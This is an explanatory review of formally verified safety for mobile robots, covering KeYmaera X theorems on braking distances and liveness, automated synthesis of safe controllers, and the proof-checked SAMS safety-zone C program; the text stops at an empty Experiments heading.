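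KeYmaera X can check this from the rates of change alone. The x coordinate changes at a rate of s times the first coordinate of d. Because d has length 1, that rate lies between −s and s. The edge of the square moves outwards at the current speed s, so the robot never overtakes it. KeYmaera X also has to show that d keeps its length of 1. This follows from the turning equation, because the changes to the two coordinates have opposite effects on the length and cancel out. Facts that stay true while the equations run are called differential invariants.

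The square simplifies the prover's arithmetic but makes the result more cautious than the physics requires. The "safe" test measures distance along the x and y axes and requires only one of the two distances to be large enough. An obstacle directly ahead along an axis can be 0.60 m away, but one at 45° to both axes must be √2 times as far, about 0.85 m.

The standard procedure for the remaining real-number arithmetic is quantifier elimination. It always reaches an answer, but its running time can grow very quickly with the number of variables.

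Theorem 2, for passive safety, follows the same pattern. While the robot is moving, its distance from the obstacle stays above s²/2b + Vs/b, which allows for an obstacle that keeps approaching while the robot brakes. The obstacle has its own square, which grows at speed V.

Theorem 3, for passive friendly safety, combines a claim about all runs of the robot with a claim that the obstacle has at least one run in which it stops in time. Proving the second claim requires a measure of progress, called a variant, in addition to facts that stay true. An obstacle that brakes for n reaction times loses nτbₒ of speed, so it stops after finitely many braking steps, and the robot has left enough room for those steps.

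The invariant for Theorem 4, on passive orientation safety, is that either the robot has room to stop before the obstacle, or the obstacle was out of view and the robot has room to stop before the edge of its view. The proof must also track how far the robot has turned since it chose the curve, which makes it by far the longest of the four.

### What people supplied and what was automatic

The table compares the length of the hint scripts that Mitsch and colleagues wrote with the work KeYmaera X did using them on an ordinary computer.

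| Theorem | Lines of script | Proof steps | Time on real arithmetic | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Static safety | 12 | 30,355 | 74 s | 89 s |
| 2. Passive safety | 12 | 51,956 | 229 s | 268 s |
| 3. Passive friendly safety | 45 | 68,620 | 342 s | 407 s |
| 4. Passive orientation safety | 15 | 173,989 | 934 s | 1,006 s |

The scripts mostly contain differential invariants and small simplifications, such as replacing a long expression with a single variable so that the arithmetic finishes in reasonable time. Mitsch and colleagues divided the work similarly in 2013, when they proved the first versions in KeYmaera. They supplied the invariants by hand, and KeYmaera completed 85% of the proof steps automatically. Most of the remaining steps were routine arithmetic simplifications that the tool could not yet automate.

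The line counts don't measure the hardest part, finding a distance formula that can be proved safe and still lets the robot move. If the formula gives a distance that is a few centimetres too short, the proof fails and someone has to work out why. A distance that is too long can be proved safe, but it makes the robot stop more often than necessary.

There are good reasons to trust the proofs. KeYmaera X accepts a step only if a small core program can justify it from the axioms of the logic, and a team that included Platzer, who also worked on the robot proofs, has verified that logic in the theorem provers Isabelle and Coq. Mitsch and colleagues also proved all the theorems in the older KeYmaera. KeYmaera's *Case Study* page links to the file of models and proofs, so anyone can rerun them. The arithmetic is a weaker point because KeYmaera X passes it to external programs, so the result also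 depends on those programs being correct.

Another study, *Formally verifying navigation safety for ground robots* (2016), used KeYmaera to verify passive and passive friendly safety for its own control algorithms. This is some evidence that the approach works outside the group that developed the tools.

### Less cautious tests

The controller in the first four theorems can only brake fully or accelerate fully. At 1.65 m from a moving obstacle, the example robot fails the passive test and has to brake as hard as it can, although coasting would have been safe. Theorem 5 lets the controller choose any acceleration a between −b and A, and replaces A with a in the formula. Coasting then requires 1.60 m and braking gently at 0.5 m/s² requires 1.55 m, so the robot can do either at 1.65 m instead of braking hard.

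Putting a into the formula is unsafe if the robot would come to a stop before the reaction time is over. The formula then carries on as though the robot had started to reverse, and so gives its position after an imaginary retreat. The real robot could have hit something at the point where it stopped. Crisafulli and colleagues found a similar mistake in the original proof of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which checked only the start and end of a time interval. For this case, Mitsch and colleagues use a separate formula, −s²/2a − Vs/a, which counts only the distance covered until the robot stops. (It is positive, because a is negative here.)

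The first four theorems also use a distance test that ignores the direction of travel. A wall 0.55 m to the side prevents the example robot from accelerating, even if the robot is driving parallel to it. The same problem occurs in tight turns. A robot that circles at 4 m/s with a radius of 1/π m goes round twice in a second and never gets more than 0.64 m from where it started. But with a reaction time of one second, the square extends 4 m in each direction.

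Under Theorem 13, the robot may also take a curve if no obstacle can reach the circle before the robot has stopped. A stationary obstacle therefore only has to be off the circle, by any distance, so the robot can drive close to a wall. If obstacles can move at 1 m/s, the example robot needs 1.10 m between them and the circle. This extension does not suit passive orientation safety, because the robot must see all around itself to know that nothing is about to cross its path.

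Theorem 2 assumes that obstacles change velocity only when the robot makes a decision, but people can change velocity at any time. Theorem 9 is more realistic because it lets obstacles change speed and direction any number of times between the robot's decisions. The required distance stays the same, because the original formula already assumed that an obstacle heads straight for the robot at top speed, and swerving only slows its approach.

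Theorem 10 covers any number of obstacles at once, each with its own top speed. A robot that can tell a wall from a person could use a top speed of zero for the wall and reserve the longer safe distance for people. The proof needs an extended logic for statements about all obstacles. KeYmaera X did not support that logic at the time, so Theorem 10 has a proof only in KeYmaera.

### Finding the safe distance automatically

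Mitsch and colleagues worked out the distance formulas themselves and then proved them. In *CESAR*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) automated the first step. They argue that engineers are good at listing what a machine can do, but that finding the exact conditions under which each action is safe is much harder, and most first attempts are wrong. Their program, CESAR, takes a model with those conditions left blank and fills them in.

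CESAR's main example is a train that must stop before a point e. It can accelerate at A or brake at B, and its controller can revise the decision at least every T seconds. This is the same problem as a robot driving straight at a wall. CESAR treats it as a game between the controller, which must keep the train from passing e, and an adversarial environment. The best possible invariant is the set of all states from which the controller can win, however long the game lasts.

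CESAR cannot calculate this set directly, because the game contains a loop that may repeat forever. It therefore makes the game harder for the controller by allowing it only to brake. Braking repeatedly has the same effect as braking once and continuing, so the loop disappears, and the equations for a braking train are easy to solve. With the train at position p and speed v, the result is e − p > v²/2B, which is the static invariant again. CESAR then asks when the train can accelerate for up to T seconds and still satisfy this condition, and finds

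e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B

If we multiply out the square and write s, ε and b for v, T and B, we get the static distance that Mitsch and colleagues derived by hand, which is the same 0.60 m for the example robot. A further step shows that no more permissive invariant exists, because if braking cannot stop the train in time, accelerating only makes matters worse. The shortest safe distance for the example robot on a straight line is therefore 0.60 m.

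In another example, a robot that cannot brake moves along a corridor with a corner and a dead end just past it. The robot can go left or down at constant speed. It has to switch from left to down at the corner to stay safe, so a plan with only one action fails in the part of the corridor before the corner. CESAR then lets the controller switch once and finds that this part is safe too, provided that the corridor is wider than the distance the robot covers between two decisions. In a narrower corridor, the robot could pass the corner before its controller ran again. Allowing a second switch does not make any more of the corridor safe.

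Kabra and colleagues also report that quantifier elimination becomes so slow on large formulas that it limits which problems CESAR can handle. Simplifying formulas along the way helps a great deal, and in one case it cut a run from more than 20 minutes to 26 seconds. When the equations of motion have no simple solution, CESAR searches for differential invariants and may produce a more cautious answer. The train moves along a line and the corridor robot moves only left or down, so neither example shows that CESAR could have found the 2017 formulas for a robot that drives along curves.

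*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to games in which the controller and the environment take turns in any order. The method handles liveness as well as safety, so one calculation can cover both reaching a goal and avoiding a collision. For each decision point, it produces a formula describing the states from which the controller can still win, and the controller may take any action that leads to another such state.

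In the introductory example, a position x must stay above zero. In each round, the controller can either add a fixed amount a to the speed v any number of times, or subtract 1 from v and choose a new value for a. After that, x changes at speed v for as long as the environment chooses. The method finds that the controller can keep x above zero exactly when x is positive and either v is not negative or a is positive. If v is negative and a is not positive, the first choice leaves v negative, and the second lowers v further for the rest of the round. The second choice is safe only if v is at least 1.

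Kabra and colleagues prove that such games always have a best possible solution. But the algorithm for calculating one in a practical form has to guess an invariant for each loop and then check it, so it can fail on a difficult loop.

Other researchers have used language models to make these guesses. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) describes an earlier system, LEMUR, in which a language model proposes an invariant, an automatic verifier checks it, and the model tries to repair it if the check fails. LEMUR solved 107 of 133 benchmark problems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than today's models. *Quokka* (2025) targets invariants that make verification faster, because a correct invariant can still be too weak to prove anything useful. Both papers are about loops in ordinary programs, whereas a robot proof also needs invariants for the equations of motion, such as the bounding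 square. The same safeguard would apply there, because KeYmaera X accepts an invariant only after proving it. A bad guess would waste computing time but would not produce a false theorem.

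## Allowing for error, and checking that the robot can still move

The distance formula for passive safety assumes that the robot measures its position and speed exactly and brakes exactly as hard as its controller commands. No real robot meets these conditions. In Theorems 5 to 10, Mitsch and colleagues proved passive safety again under more realistic assumptions, changing one at a time. The table shows how each theorem changes the passive distance. For the example robot, with a speed of 1 m/s and acceleration and braking of 1 m/s², the original distance is 1.70 m if obstacles move at up to 1 m/s and the reaction time is 0.05 seconds.

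| Theorem | What the model now allows | Change to the passive distance | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any acceleration a from −b to A | a replaces A (with a separate formula if the robot stops within ε) | 1.60 m when coasting |
| 6 | A position reading wrong by up to Δp | Add Δp | 1.80 m for an error of 10 cm |
| 7 | Motors and brakes that deliver only a fraction of the command, at least Δa | bΔa replaces b | 3.30 m for brakes at half strength |
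| 8 | A speed reading ŝ wrong by up to Δs | ŝ + Δs replaces s | 1.92 m for an error of 0.1 m/s |
| 9 | Obstacles that change velocity at any moment | None | 1.70 m |
| 10 | Any number of obstacles, each with its own top speed V(i) | As in Theorem 5, with V(i) in place of V for each obstacle | 0.60 m from a wall, 1.70 m from a person, at full acceleration |

Theorems 5, 9 and 10 make the model more realistic without increasing the required safety distance. Theorem 5 has a separate formula for when the robot can stop within one reaction time, but it rarely matters for the example robot, which can do this only at speeds below 5 cm/s.

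### Errors in position, speed and braking

In Theorem 6, the controller uses a reported position that may be off by up to Δp. If Δp is 10 cm, the robot may accelerate only if the obstacle appears to be more than 1.80 m away. The true distance at that point can be anything from 1.70 m to 1.90 m, so the robot sometimes brakes earlier than it needs to. The error must stay within Δp at every decision. Unless it corrects its position against something fixed, a robot that tracks its position by counting wheel turns will eventually exceed any limit because its errors add up. The engineer can account for errors in an obstacle's position without a new theorem by enlarging the obstacle by the size of the error.

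A speed error of 0.1 m/s adds about 21 cm to the distance the robot must keep from an obstacle, because a faster robot needs more room to stop and also gives the obstacle more time to approach. The error also causes a problem when the robot is nearly at rest, since the robot could still be moving at 0.1 m/s when the reading is zero. In the model, the option of staying stopped depends on the true speed, which the controller doesn't know. Mitsch and colleagues justify this by saying that the option describes physics and not a decision, because a robot that keeps braking eventually stops. This is reasonable if the real program holds the brakes on, but a program that releases them whenever it reads zero would not match the model.

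Weak brakes increase the required distance much more. Theorem 7 multiplies every acceleration command by a factor between Δa and 1, which can change from one decision to the next. In the worst case, the robot accelerates fully on a dry floor and then has to brake on a wet patch. With brakes at half strength, the example robot needs 1 m to stop instead of 0.50 m, and the obstacle covers 2 m in that time instead of 1 m. The remaining 0.30 m of the required distance comes from the reaction time.

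The original passive formula also gives 3.30 m if one enters 0.5 m/s² for the brakes. Theorem 7 is still useful because under Theorem 2 the robot always brakes at exactly b, which excludes a robot whose brakes are sometimes better than their worst, even though that robot seems obviously safer. However, the factor can only weaken a command, so if a ramp makes the robot accelerate faster than its motors can, the engineer has to choose a larger A.

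Real robots have all three errors at once, but the 2017 article proves a separate theorem for each. Putting all three changes into one formula gives a distance of 3.83 m for the errors in the table. That distance is probably safe, but an engineer should prove the combined model before relying on it. The proof may not take much work. The hint scripts for position and speed errors were 12 lines each, the same as for passive safety without errors, and the script for weak brakes was 21 lines.

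### Errors without a firm limit

Mitsch and colleagues assume that each error can take any value within an interval, however unlikely, but none outside it. They need this firm limit because their proofs cover every possible run, including the one with the largest errors. A normal distribution has no such limit, so if a satellite receiver's error followed one exactly, the robot could be a kilometre from its measured position in some run, and no useful safe distance would exist. The proofs can accommodate other error distributions as long as the errors have a guaranteed limit. Platzer has also developed a stochastic version of differential dynamic logic for reasoning about probabilities.

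Engineers often have only a probable limit on a quantity such as an obstacle's speed. Mitsch and colleagues suggest that one could, for example, set the obstacles' top speed V using a range of two standard deviations, and accept a probability of safety instead of a guarantee. They don't calculate this probability, and it is easy to overestimate. If walking speeds follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people walk faster than two standard deviations above the average. If 200 people use a corridor each day, the theorem doesn't cover four or five of them.

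Sensor readings are far more frequent. A robot that decides every 0.05 seconds takes 72,000 readings an hour. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding its error limit, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will within an hour is about 7%. Most such errors would do no harm, because a collision would also require the error to be in the dangerous direction while an obstacle was at just the wrong distance. The risk of a collision is therefore lower than 7%, but the proof cannot show how much lower. Real errors are also rarely independent. For example, a shiny floor may distort every reading for several seconds.

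### The cost in speed

An engineer who knows how much room the robot will have in a building can solve the same formulas for its top speed. The table gives this speed, rounded down, for the example robot when the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, as in a corridor, and when it is 0.25 m away, as in a doorway.

| Assumptions | 1.25 m clear | 0.25 m clear |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles never move | 1.48 m/s | 0.61 m/s |
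| Obstacles move at up to 1 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| … and the position may be wrong by 10 cm | 0.71 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| … or the speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 m/s | 0.67 m/s (as read) | 0.02 m/s (as read) |
| … or the brakes may work at half strength | 0.42 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| … or all three | 0.29 m/s (as read) | may not accelerate |

This robot takes 14 seconds to travel a 20 m corridor if nothing else moves, 26 seconds if obstacles might move, and 47 seconds if the brakes might also be at half strength. With all three errors, it cannot get through the doorway. Even when its speed reading is zero, it needs about 38 cm of clearance before it may accelerate, and after subtracting the position error it can count on only 15 cm.

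Theorem 10 can recover much of this speed. A robot that recognises the door frame as fixed may pass it at 0.61 m/s instead of 0.12 m/s, if its readings and brakes are reliable. But safety then depends on the robot recognising obstacles correctly, because the theorem does not cover a person whom the robot has mistaken for part of the wall.

The formula also shows that better brakes would shorten this robot's required distance far more than a faster computer would. Of the 1.70 m, the robot's own braking accounts for 0.50 m, the obstacle's approach during that braking for 1.00 m, and the reaction time for only 0.20 m. Halving the reaction time to 0.025 seconds reduces the distance to 1.60 m, whereas doubling the braking power reduces it to 0.90 m.

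### Wrong numbers next to a correct theorem

The appendix to the 2017 article lists such distances and speeds for five robots. All the values for stationary obstacles fit the formula, but the passive distances repeat the static ones. The printed passive distances are 0.61, 0.28, 1.42, 0.33 and 0.66 m, whereas the formula gives 1.70, 0.80, 3.82, 0.90 and 2.96 m.

Three of the ten passive speeds are also wrong. Two of the corridor speeds appear to have been swapped. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² among obstacles moving at up to 1 m/s is given a speed of 0.4 m/s but should have 1.30 m/s. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² among obstacles moving at up to 2 m/s is given 1.3 m/s but should have 0.40 m/s. At 1.3 m/s it would need 3.95 m of clearance, and the corridor has only 1.25 m. The same robot is given a speed of 1 m/s in the doorway, although according to the formula it cannot accelerate there at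 all. All these values were already in the 2016 preprint by Mitsch and colleagues, and the journal version repeats the errors.

These errors don't cast doubt on the theorems, because somebody worked out and typed the tables separately. The same thing can happen on a real robot when an engineer copies a number from a document into a configuration file. The robot then runs a verified rule with the wrong constant, and an inspector who checks only that the rule has a proof will not notice. A rough check would have caught most of the table errors, such as checking that the safe distance is longer for an obstacle that can approach than for one that cannot.

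Printed formulas can also contain errors. When the robot would stop within one reaction time, Theorem 5 gives its stopping distance as −s²/2a, but the condition printed for Theorem 10 uses −s²/a, which is twice as long. The discrepancy is harmless because it only makes the robot more cautious, but it is a reason to copy conditions from the file that KeYmaera X checked rather than from the article.

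### Reaching a waypoint

Mitsch and colleagues also proved liveness properties, to show that a safe robot can still get where it is going. Theorem 11 is about a robot on a straight line with no obstacles, which has to stop near a waypoint g. The goal region extends a distance Δg on either side of the waypoint, and the theorem combines two claims:

⟨model⟩(g − Δg < p) ∧ [model](p < g + Δg)

At least one run enters the region, and no run goes past its far end. This requires the robot to arrive slowly enough to stop inside. If its approach speed is V_g, it may travel V_g·ε into the region before it starts braking, and then needs another V_g²/2b to stop. The sum of these distances must be less than 2Δg, the length of the region. At 0.5 m/s the example robot needs a region longer than 15 cm, and at 1 m/s one longer than 55 cm.

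Mitsch and colleagues introduce V_g as a speed limit for driving close to the goal. In the model printed in 2017, however, it applies to the whole route, because neither option for speeding up allows the robot to exceed it. A robot that has to stop within 15 cm would so be limited to 0.5 m/s the whole way. A planner could avoid this by setting a first waypoint with a large region and then a second with a small one.

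Like the earlier proof that an obstacle can stop in time, this one needs a measure of progress. The measure is the number of further decisions the robot would make before entering the region if it kept its present speed. KeYmaera X has to prove that the robot can always reduce this number by one.

### Crossing an intersection

Theorem 12 adds a moving obstacle whose straight path crosses the robot's. An obstacle that parks on the crossing would block the robot forever, so the theorem assumes it never drives slower than a minimum speed V_min. Mitsch and colleagues note that other rules would work, such as a traffic light that limits how long the crossing stays blocked.

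The robot may go first if it would reach the crossing before the obstacle could, even with the obstacle accelerating the whole way. It may go second without slowing down if the obstacle would have passed the crossing by then even at its minimum speed. Otherwise it follows the rules for passive safety and waits if necessary. Suppose the example robot is 2 m from the crossing and moving at 1 m/s, so it arrives in 2 seconds. In that time, an obstacle that starts at 1 m/s and accelerates at 1 m/s² covers 4 m, and one that keeps to a minimum speed of 0.5 m/s covers 1 m. The robot may therefore go first if the obstacle is more than 4 m from the crossing, and may go second without slowing down if the obstacle is less than 1 m away. If the obstacle is between 1 m and 4 m away, the robot has to be ready to stop.

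The theorem establishes that the robot can get across and that the robot and the obstacle are never at the crossing point at the same moment. Both are points in this model, so an obstacle that starts 4.01 m away could arrive when the robot's centre is only millimetres past the crossing. An engineer would have to add the lengths of the two vehicles.

### "Can reach" and "will reach by a deadline"

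Theorems 11 and 12 establish that a robot can reach its goal while following the safety rules, but not that a particular control program will get it there. Their models allow the robot to brake or stand still at any time, so a robot that never moves also fits the models.

For a robot that will arrive, the controller needs less freedom. In Theorem 14, the robot may stand still only inside the goal region. Elsewhere it has to accelerate when it can, or else adjust its speed towards V_g. The deadline T must allow time to reach the approach speed, drive to the region, stop, and react once:

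T > (V_g − s)/A + (g − Δg − p)/V_g + V_g/b + ε

If the example robot starts from rest 5 m before the region, it needs a deadline of more than 11.05 seconds at an approach speed of 0.5 m/s, or more than 7.05 seconds at 1 m/s. The faster approach requires the longer goal region.

Theorem 15 does the same for the intersection. Once the obstacle has passed, the robot must accelerate as hard as it can. If the obstacle starts 10 m from the crossing and never drives slower than 0.5 m/s, it will have passed within 20 seconds. A robot waiting 2 m from the crossing then needs up to 0.05 seconds to detect this and 2 seconds to drive there, so it will be across after little more than 22 seconds.

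Both deadline theorems make a claim about all runs, but [α]φ covers only the runs that pass every test, because a failed test discards the run. Such a claim can therefore be true even when the controller is faulty. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, describe two modelling mistakes that lead to this. In one, the obstacles always move out of the way, so even a controller that never brakes passes as safe. In the other, the assumptions rule out every situation in which the controller matters, or even every run, so nothing can violate the property. They proved that certain conditions on the assumptions and the loop invariant prevent both mistakes.

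The first mistake somewhat resembles a step in Theorems 1 to 8. Whenever the robot is about to accelerate, the model gives the obstacle an arbitrary new position and discards the run if that position is too close. The theorems still hold because the runs also include all those in which the obstacle stays where it was. In Theorem 10, each obstacle's position changes only when the obstacle moves, so this concern does not arise.

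The second mistake is a problem for Theorem 14 as printed. To rule out this mistake, Mitsch and colleagues added a claim that at least one run meets the deadline condition. But the condition requires only that the robot is not beyond the region and, if the deadline has passed, has stopped inside it. A robot that has not set off already meets this condition, because the deadline has not passed.

The printed controller has this problem. It must accelerate as long as it could still slow to V_g before the region. After that, it must choose an acceleration that brings it down to V_g within a single reaction time. Starting 5 m away with V_g = 0.5 m/s, the example robot has reached about 2.2 m/s by then and would have to brake at 34 m/s², but it can manage only 1 m/s². No choice passes the test, so every run ends after about two seconds, and the claim about the 11-second deadline is true because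 no run lasts that long. The invariant published with the proof keeps the speed at or below V_g throughout, so the model in the proof file probably has a speed limit that the printed one lacks. Anyone who relies on Theorem 14 should check the proof file for that limit. Theorem 15 has a better safeguard because it also claims that at least one run gets past the crossing, and the robot is not past the crossing at the start.

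### Following a curved path

The four liveness theorems cover motion in straight lines. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proves liveness for a robot that follows arcs and lines from one waypoint to the next. Its model does not include obstacles, so a planner has to supply waypoints that keep the robot clear of them. The robot also has to stay within a fixed tolerance of the path and reach the waypoint at a permitted speed.

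Their liveness theorem has the form [α](… → ⟨β⟩ …). However long the robot has been driving, if it is still moving forwards and the waypoint is still ahead, it can reach the waypoint at a permitted speed. This is stronger than Theorem 11, where one successful run from the start is enough, but weaker than a guarantee of arrival by a deadline, because the robot might not reach the waypoint even though it can. Liveness was also harder to prove than safety, taking 225,607 proof steps and 589 human interventions, compared with 53,883 steps and 279 interventions.

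Bohrer and colleagues use a single tolerance for imperfect steering, imperfect motors and any other difference between the real motion and the equations. This is simpler than a separate theorem for each error, but the guarantee assumes perfect sensors. They tested the approach on a simulated car with a tolerance of 1 m, using a runtime monitor to record how often the car's motion departed from the model. On a rectangular course, it departed 8% of the time with a standard steering controller averaging 6.3 m/s, and 14% of the time with a faster version averaging 12.6 m/s. On a course with wide curves, at 29.5 m/s, it departed 66% of the time. The car never violated the safety property. Bohrer and colleagues' statement that the formal guarantees applied most of the time is true of the rectangular course but not of the curved one, where the guarantees applied only about a third of the time.

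## Proving the code: the SAMS safety component

Researchers in the German project SAMS worked on a C program that a vehicle can run, which the hybrid-system proofs don't cover. The program calculates the area a driverless vehicle would sweep through if it had to stop now. A laser scanner monitors this area, and the vehicle brakes if anything is in it. In *Guaranteeing Functional Safety* (2012), Täubig, Frese and colleagues describe how they designed the program, proved most of it correct in Isabelle and had it certified. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) led the project from 2006 to 2009, with the University of Bremen and the scanner manufacturer Leuze as partners.

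### Fixed and computed safety zones

Driverless factory vehicles already had laser scanners with safety zones, but an installer had to draw each zone by hand. The vehicle switched between zones according to its speed. According to the project's final report, *Schlussbericht des Projektes SAMS* (Lüth, 2010), comparable scanners from the manufacturer Sick held four or eight sets of zones. Each zone must be long enough for the fastest speed it serves, so a slower vehicle stops for obstacles it would not have reached. Bends need extra zones.

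The SAMS program instead calculates a new zone in every control cycle. It can only stop the vehicle, and leaves steering and route planning to other software. Lüth contrasts this with the dynamic window approach, which combines collision avoidance with choosing a path, so a certifier has to examine much more code. In the terms used for the hybrid-system proofs, SAMS aims for static safety.

### Predicting how the vehicle brakes

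The program needs four inputs:

- the lowest and highest values that the vehicle's speed v and turning rate ω could have, allowing for measurement error
- the corner points of the vehicle's outline
- one or more measured braking distances on a straight line, including one from top speed
- the latency Δt, which covers the age of the sensor data, the length of a control cycle and the reaction time of the brakes

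Only the first input changes while the vehicle drives.

Braking distance rises more and more steeply with speed, so a straight line between two points on its graph lies above the curve. The program therefore joins the measured points with straight lines and never underestimates the braking distance at speeds between them. Suppose a cart brakes at 1 m/s² and the installer measures a braking distance of 2 m from its top speed of 2 m/s. The line from zero to this point gives 1 m for a speed of 1 m/s, which is twice the true distance. A second measurement at 1 m/s corrects this to 0.5 m.

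Measuring braking distances in bends would make installation much harder, so the team derived them from the straight ones. A vehicle in a bend has more kinetic energy than one driving straight at the same speed, because it is also rotating. The program calculates a straight-line speed with at least as much energy:

v_S = √(v² + D²ω²)

Here D is the distance from the vehicle's reference point to the farthest point of its outline. The formula is conservative because it treats the whole mass as if it were at that distance. The program looks up the braking distance for v_S and divides it by v_S to get what Täubig and colleagues call a characteristic time, t. Before it stops, the vehicle will travel s = v(t + Δt) along its curve and turn through an angle α = ω(t + Δt).

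If the cart drives at 1 m/s, turns at 1 radian (57°) per second and has D = 0.5 m, then v_S is 1.12 m/s. The two measurements above give a braking distance of 0.68 m at that speed, so t is about 0.61 seconds. With a latency of 0.1 seconds, the cart travels 0.71 m and turns through 40°. The same formulas work when a vehicle drives straight, where α is zero, and when it spins on the spot, where s is zero but the corners still swing outwards.

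### From braking distance to safety zone

As the vehicle brakes, each corner of its outline moves along an arc. The program encloses each arc using its two end points and a few points just outside the curve, where tangents to the arc meet. It then takes the convex hull of all these points, the shape a rubber band would form stretched around them. The hull contains everything the vehicle could touch on that path.

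Since speed and turning rate are known only within limits, so are s and α. The program repeats the calculation for four extreme cases, combining the smallest and largest s with the smallest and largest α, and puts one hull around all four. A small gap remains. If the vehicle turns through an angle between the two extremes, it can stop slightly outside the straight line between the extreme stopping positions, just as an arc bulges beyond its chord. The program therefore widens the hull on every side by a buffer radius:

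q = ⅙((α_max − α_min)/2)² · s_max + (1 − cos((α_max − α_min)/2)) · D

In this formula, s_max is the longest distance the vehicle might travel in either direction. If s_max is 1 m and the vehicle's angle is uncertain by 0.2 radians in total, the buffer is about 4 mm.

In the last step, the program divides the scanner's view into narrow sectors and lists how far the zone reaches in each. If the scanner measures a shorter distance in any sector, the vehicle must stop.

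### Choices that made the proof easier

Täubig and colleagues concluded that one can't make an arbitrary existing algorithm safe afterwards. They chose several features of SAMS with the proof in mind. For example, a zone may always be larger than necessary, so each approximation needs only a proof that its result contains the area from the previous step.

Convex hulls suit this kind of argument. The program stores a hull as an unsorted list of points without recording which corners are neighbours, so two nearly identical corners cause no trouble. Täubig and colleagues found the proofs about hulls "mathematically pleasing". The proof of the buffer radius was much more laborious because it required long calculations with sines and cosines, which Isabelle does not handle well.

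The team also changed the last step to simplify its specification. At first, each distance in the list described a single ray from the scanner. Rays leave gaps between them, so they cannot contain an area. After the team switched to sectors, the specification could require the sectors to contain the part of the zone within the scanner's view.

### Writing geometry into the C code

The programmers wrote a specification above each C function, in a comment that compilers ignore. A "requires" clause lists what must be true before the function runs, an "ensures" clause what must be true afterwards, and a "modifies" clause which parts of memory the function may change. For the function that calculates a zone from a single s and α, the main part of the "ensures" clause amounts to this:

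for every point p of the robot, arc(s, α, p) ⊆ safety zone

A clause in the specification requires the whole path of every point to lie inside the zone. It leaves open how the function constructs the zone, so the specification and the code are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

*The Importance of Being Formal* (Frese, Hausmann and colleagues, 2009) illustrates that danger with a function that decides whether a point is inside a polygon. A common method is to go round the polygon and check that the point is to the left of every edge. A programmer could use the same rule as the specification, and the proof would be easy. But the rule is wrong for a polygon with a dent, because it leaves out part of the interior. If a user entered a dented outline for the robot, the program would treat the robot as smaller than it is, and the proof would still succeed.

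Frese and colleagues instead defined the inside as the outline together with everything it cuts off from the rest of the plane. While trying to prove that the left-of-edge rule agrees with this definition for convex polygons, they found a case they had overlooked. If all the corners lie on one line, the rule accepts every point on that line, no matter how far from the polygon. This would be dangerous in a polygon that represents free space.

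To connect the specifications to the code, the team built a tool that translates annotated C into Isabelle. As Lüth and Walter explain in *Certifiable specification and verification of C programs*, the tool starts from a function's "ensures" clause and works backwards, one statement at a time, to find what must have been true at the start. A person then has to prove that the "requires" clause guarantees this. For a 40-line function that finds the points around an arc, the tool produced 22 statements to prove. It proved ten about memory addresses automatically, which left eight technical ones and four about geometry.

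A completed proof also shows that the function finishes, never divides by zero, stays within its arrays and changes only the memory it is allowed to. The team proved each function separately, assuming that the functions it calls meet their own specifications. The reasoning is not circular because the code follows MISRA C, a set of rules for safety-critical programs that forbids functions from calling themselves.

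### The effort

Proofs about the code first required definitions of arcs, hulls and moving outlines in Isabelle. *Experiences in Applying Formal Verification in Robotics*, by Walter, Täubig and Lüth, reports that this groundwork filled 11 theory files with about 110 definitions and 510 lemmas and theorems. One researcher with a good background in mathematics but no experience with Isabelle wrote them in about five months.

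The C program has 39 functions and 5,339 lines, of which 2,535 are comments and specifications. Täubig and colleagues put the total effort at roughly 30 person-months, including the documents for certification. They asked experienced project managers in industry to estimate the effort of developing and certifying the same software conventionally, and received two answers, 12 and 87 person-months. Two estimates are too few to show whether proof saves effort, and the 30 person-months exclude the work of building the verification tool. That tool includes 14,000 lines of Haskell and 1,150 theorems, though other projects can reuse it.

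The proofs also take work to maintain. Walter and colleagues report that many proofs break after small changes to the code, such as reordering two statements, even if the program still does the same thing. Isabelle can recheck the proofs automatically, but a person has to repair those that fail.

### What Isabelle checked and what it did not

The team proved 29 of the 39 functions in Isabelle. The table shows how they justified the main steps.

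| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The braking formulas follow from the physical assumptions | Proof on paper, partly formalised in Isabelle |
| The C code calculates those formulas | Isabelle |
| The zone for a single s and α contains the whole swept area | Isabelle |
| The buffer radius is large enough for a range of s and α | Isabelle |
| The list of scanner distances covers the zone | Proof on paper, and tests of the code |
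| The main function combines all the steps correctly | Proof on paper, and tests of the code |

Walter and colleagues wrote earlier that Isabelle had proved both the braking model and the zone correct. The 2012 article is more precise about the braking model. Isabelle checked that the code matches the formulas, and people checked on paper that the formulas match the physics.

The last two rows are the weakest evidence about the code. A mistake in the scanner distances could make the vehicle unsafe despite the earlier proofs, because these distances determine whether it stops. The team had redesigned this step partly to make it easier to prove, but ran short of time and agreed with the certifier to test it instead. As a result, no single machine-checked theorem connects the measured speed to the decision to stop.

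During the proof, Walter and colleagues discovered a mistake in how they handled speeding. At first, the specification required an emergency stop whenever the vehicle exceeded the highest speed with a measured braking distance. Vehicles often exceed it slightly, so the team decided to extrapolate the distance instead, using the square of the speed. This is correct for brakes with constant force, but the assumptions also allow brakes that remove energy at a constant rate, and their braking distance grows with the cube of the speed. The extrapolation therefore had to use the cube. At 10% above the highest measured speed, the square rule adds 21% to the distance and the cube rule adds 33%.

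The design documents attached to Lüth's report record another correction, from September 2009. The calculation of the limits for s and α had been wrong whenever speed and turning rate had opposite signs, which includes every forward turn to one side. The log has no account of how the team found this error, so it cannot be credited to the proofs. Both corrections came after the project's acceptance presentation in June 2009. The log also lists version 1.7 of the braking document for the certifier's review in September, although the cube rule first appears in version 1.8. This is probably a slip, but anyone relying on the certificate should check which version it covers.

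### Experiments

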